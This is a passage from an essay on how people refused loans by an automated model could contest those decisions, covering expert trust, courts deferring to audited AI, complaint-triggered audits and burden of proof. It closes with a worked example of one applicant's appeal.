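| Question | Why did you refuse me, and what could I change? | Is it acceptable to decide loans this way? |
| Contents | The facts that counted, the effect of changing them, how to object | The rules, error rates, suitability of the data, faults found |
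| Who can use it | The applicant or someone helping her | Journalists, legislators, rival experts, other applicants |
| What it leaves out | Patterns across applicants | The reason for any particular refusal |

Kaminski and Urban defend an individual right to contest decisions, in addition to oversight of the whole system. As Keller and Drake quote them, contestation reveals whether a system is inconsistent or arbitrary, and giving reasons forces the decision-maker to commit to a position that others can examine. Kaminski and Urban sort existing contestation schemes by whether they rely on precise rules or general standards, and by whether they mainly guarantee a procedure or give people substantive rights. A substantive rule that a lender may not count a repaid debt would help an applicant much more than a precise procedural rule such as "answer within 30 days."

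An individual right to challenge decisions falls short because few people use it. Oversight of the whole system covers everyone else but gives them no chance to be heard, so both are needed, and they need to be connected.

### Trusting an expert she can't check

The applicant may not be able to follow the auditor's work, but the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on an expert can still be rational. If she has good reasons to think that the auditor has good reasons for a conclusion, then she has good reasons to accept it. Scientists also rely on each other this way, and one of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have established the result alone.

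The question then becomes how she can know that the auditor is competent and honest. Alvin Goldman considered a difficult version of this question in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a layperson faces two experts who disagree. For example, the lender's statistician might say the model treated her properly, and an auditor might say it didn't. Goldman lists five things she can look at: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their qualifications, any interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

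Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they are not independent. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and the affected person starts with no idea of the answer. If two experts agree after working separately, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1 (4 × 4), or about 94%. If the second trusted the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Two auditors who used the lender's summary of its own data would be closer to the second case.

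Track records are more useful, though a layperson needs a way to see whether the expert was right. Goldman's example is a predicted eclipse, since people who can't do the astronomy can still see the sky go dark. An ombudsman's office could publish a similar record, for example that it judged 30 debts to be wrong last year and creditors confirmed 27 of those errors. An applicant can understand that record even though she can't check a claim that a model is fair. No such record exists for claims that an applicant's true risk is below 8%, because nobody ever observes the true risk.

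She can also look at interests, starting with whether the lender chose and paid the auditor, which made a large difference in Gujarat. But most applicants will never make these comparisons, and they usually can't choose their proxy. A public authority therefore has to compare proxies for them and publish enough for somebody to notice if it does this badly.

### If courts deferred to audits

Caputo's proposal that courts defer to government AI that has passed an audit would not cover a private lender, so suppose that a public agency makes the 100,000 loan decisions. Under "deference to audit", as he calls it, a court would presume that the technical part of its decisions was reasonable if the agency had:

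- kept a public file on the system, including the source of its data
- measured how well it performs, including for different groups of people
- tested it for failures, for instance with inputs designed to mislead it
- monitored it in use and logged every change
- had someone independent verify that all this met the set standards

A challenger can still overcome the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed, but not by simply asserting that AI is untrustworthy. To make her case, she can draw on the same file that protects the agency.

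Caputo admits that the scheme depends on capable auditors. A court can see that an agency produced the documents, but it can't tell whether they are accurate. Auditors inside the agency may share the blind spots of the people they check. Outside bodies, such as inspectors general and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would need more technical staff. He also says his proposal would fail if the cost of auditing grows in step with the complexity of the models.

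A wrongly refused applicant's chances of correcting the decision depend largely on the kind of mistake. The presumption covers the technical part of a decision, so the applicant with the receipt should be able to show that her debt record was false without attacking the model. The applicant whose payments to her brother looked like loan instalments is worse off, because she would have to show that the tests had overlooked family transfers, which means reading the file and probably hiring an expert.

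Suppose also that the audit found 1,000 wrong refusals among 30,000, or about 3.3%, and that the standard allows 4%. The agency passes, and the court presumes that the model is reasonable in all 30,000 cases. The 1,000 people wrongly refused would then find it harder to challenge their refusals in court, although passing an audit shows only that mistakes are rare and gives no reason to leave a known mistake uncorrected.

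Caputo wants individuals to have help before they reach court. Agencies would use AI to explain to each claimant why their claim was refused, what further evidence might help, and when to appeal. He expects this to reduce errors, because people could see when the agency had made a mistake. He also warns that a model can invent plausible reasons, so the agency should check each explanation against the record and the system's behaviour in similar cases. Deference to audits seems acceptable if these appeals work well, but if they work poorly, deference would mainly protect the agency.

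### Connecting complaints with audits

A procedure that joins the two levels needs a rule for when complaints lead to an audit. Suppose complaints about wrongly listed debts average four a year for each of the lender's five data suppliers. If ten complaints about one supplier in a year triggered an audit, chance alone would cause an unnecessary audit about once every 25 years. A fault that tripled a supplier's average to twelve would trigger an audit about three times in four. But a small lender might never receive ten complaints about anything, and the threshold would miss errors affecting people who don't complain. A single complaint upheld by the lender or ombudsman should trigger a smaller check, in which the lender searches its other files for the same mistake.

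The audit's findings should then reach people who never complained. Caputo discusses a court's options when it finds an agency's system unlawful. Cancelling every decision could leave millions of people waiting even though the flaw never affected them. Sending the matter back to the agency without cancelling anything is less disruptive, but may be too little if the system systematically refused eligible people. A middle option is to reopen only the affected cases, much as New Jersey rechecked breath tests that involved three samples. The lender can do this only if it has kept the old applications and the version of the model used to decide them. A sensible rule would also protect borrowers who benefited from the mistake, since few people would support a search that might make them lose their own loans.

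With some faults, such as the gap between men's and women's approval rates, it is unclear which individuals were harmed. The lender would then have to correct the model and decide all 7,000 refused women's applications again.

The burden of proof matters just as much. The Delft participants disliked having to prove their innocence, and Robodebt required old payslips from people who often no longer had them. US credit card law, one of the schemes Kaminski and Urban compare, offers a better model. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing can generally withhold that amount while the card company investigates, and the company has at most 90 days to correct the charge or explain why it stands. EU discrimination law also shifts the burden to the defendant once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination.

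A loan applicant could say that she had repaid a debt, and the lender would have to confirm the debt with the creditor or stop counting it. Some applicants would lie, but the lender would catch most of them with one enquiry to the creditor, and the rest would gain only a recalculation. The lender should not have to prove that a 9% risk estimate is correct for one person, because nobody could.

Lay members could help decide what experts look for. Kaminski and Malgieri's *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* describes how privacy and AI law, which used to centre on individuals, has recently turned towards involving the groups that a system affects. American research ethics boards must already include at least one non-scientist and one member with no other connection to the institution. A lay member of an audit board couldn't check a regression, but someone who sends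 money to relatives might ask how the model treats such payments, and anyone can say whether a refusal letter makes sense.

But a lay member can't speak for 30,000 refused applicants, and two lay members on a board of seven will lose any vote where the experts all oppose them. Giving lay members powers that don't need a majority would probably help more. For example, any two members could add a question to the audit, and the auditor would have to answer it in writing.

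The public summary should be short. It could give the number of complaints received and upheld, cases reopened and results changed, list the faults found, and describe anything the company removed. People with the same problem could then recognise it, which most other Robodebt debtors could not do when a tribunal ruled for one of them in 2017.

This gives the auditor a good deal of power over people she may never meet, so someone must be able to challenge her too. Many failures by an auditor have nothing to do with statistics. She may have ignored a document the applicant sent, closed a complaint without giving reasons, missed a deadline, or worked for the lender the year before. A court or tribunal can check these things without redoing the analysis. A welfare recipient who knew of the tribunal's March 2017 ruling would have had strong grounds to ask Australia's Ombudsman to reconsider his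 April 2017 report.

For disputes over the analysis itself, repeat checks like those in Gujarat could show how often the auditor made errors. The applicant should also remain free to bring her own case, whatever the auditor concludes. An adverse finding might count as evidence against her, but it should not decide her claim unless she had a chance to answer it.

### One applicant goes through the procedure

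Suppose these rules apply to the lender. On 2 March it refuses the applicant's request for €5,000 because the model estimates her chance of default at 12%. In its letter, the lender lists every debt the model counted, including €2,400 that she repaid two years ago. It also tells her that an independent complaint office can help her for free.

She sends the receipt on 5 March. The lender now has 14 days to confirm the debt with the creditor or drop it. On 9 March a caseworker from the office phones her, explains the list and asks whether anything else about her finances has changed. She says her income was low last year because she was on parental leave, and that she has been back at work since January. Nobody had asked her about this before, and the lender's record was out of date rather than false.

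The creditor confirms the repayment on 16 March, and the caseworker watches the lender rerun the application. Without the old debt, the estimate falls to 9%, still above the lender's limit. Adding her current salary lowers it to 7%. An auditor who had found the debt but never spoken to her would have reported that the refusal was correct.

Before issuing the new decision, the lender offers to pay her €3,000 immediately if she withdraws the complaint. The caseworker tells her she will probably get the full amount within a week. She decides to wait, and the lender approves the €5,000 on 20 March.

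Under the rules, her withdrawal would have ended only her own case. The lender still has to search for the same mistake elsewhere, because it has accepted that the debt record was wrong. It finds 6,000 refused applications from the past year that relied on records from the same supplier. An auditor chosen by the regulator compares those records with the creditors' own and finds that 240 applicants' records include debts they had already repaid. When the lender reruns those 240 applications, 90 fall below the limit.

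The lender writes to all 240. It offers the 90 a new decision, though some no longer want the money. It tells the other 150 that their files were wrong but the correction did not change the result, and it explains which facts now matter most. The regulator's summary gives these numbers and names the supplier, so other lenders can check their own records.

One of the 150 writes back. According to the letter, regular loan instalments raised his risk, but he has no such loan, and the payments go to his brother. The auditor had checked only debts from the supplier, so she replies that his complaint is outside her audit and closes it. He appeals, and a tribunal tells her to reopen it because she did not address the fact he raised. The lender reruns his application without the payments, and his estimated risk drops from 10% to 6%. The caseworker asks his permission before contacting his brother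 to confirm what the money was for.
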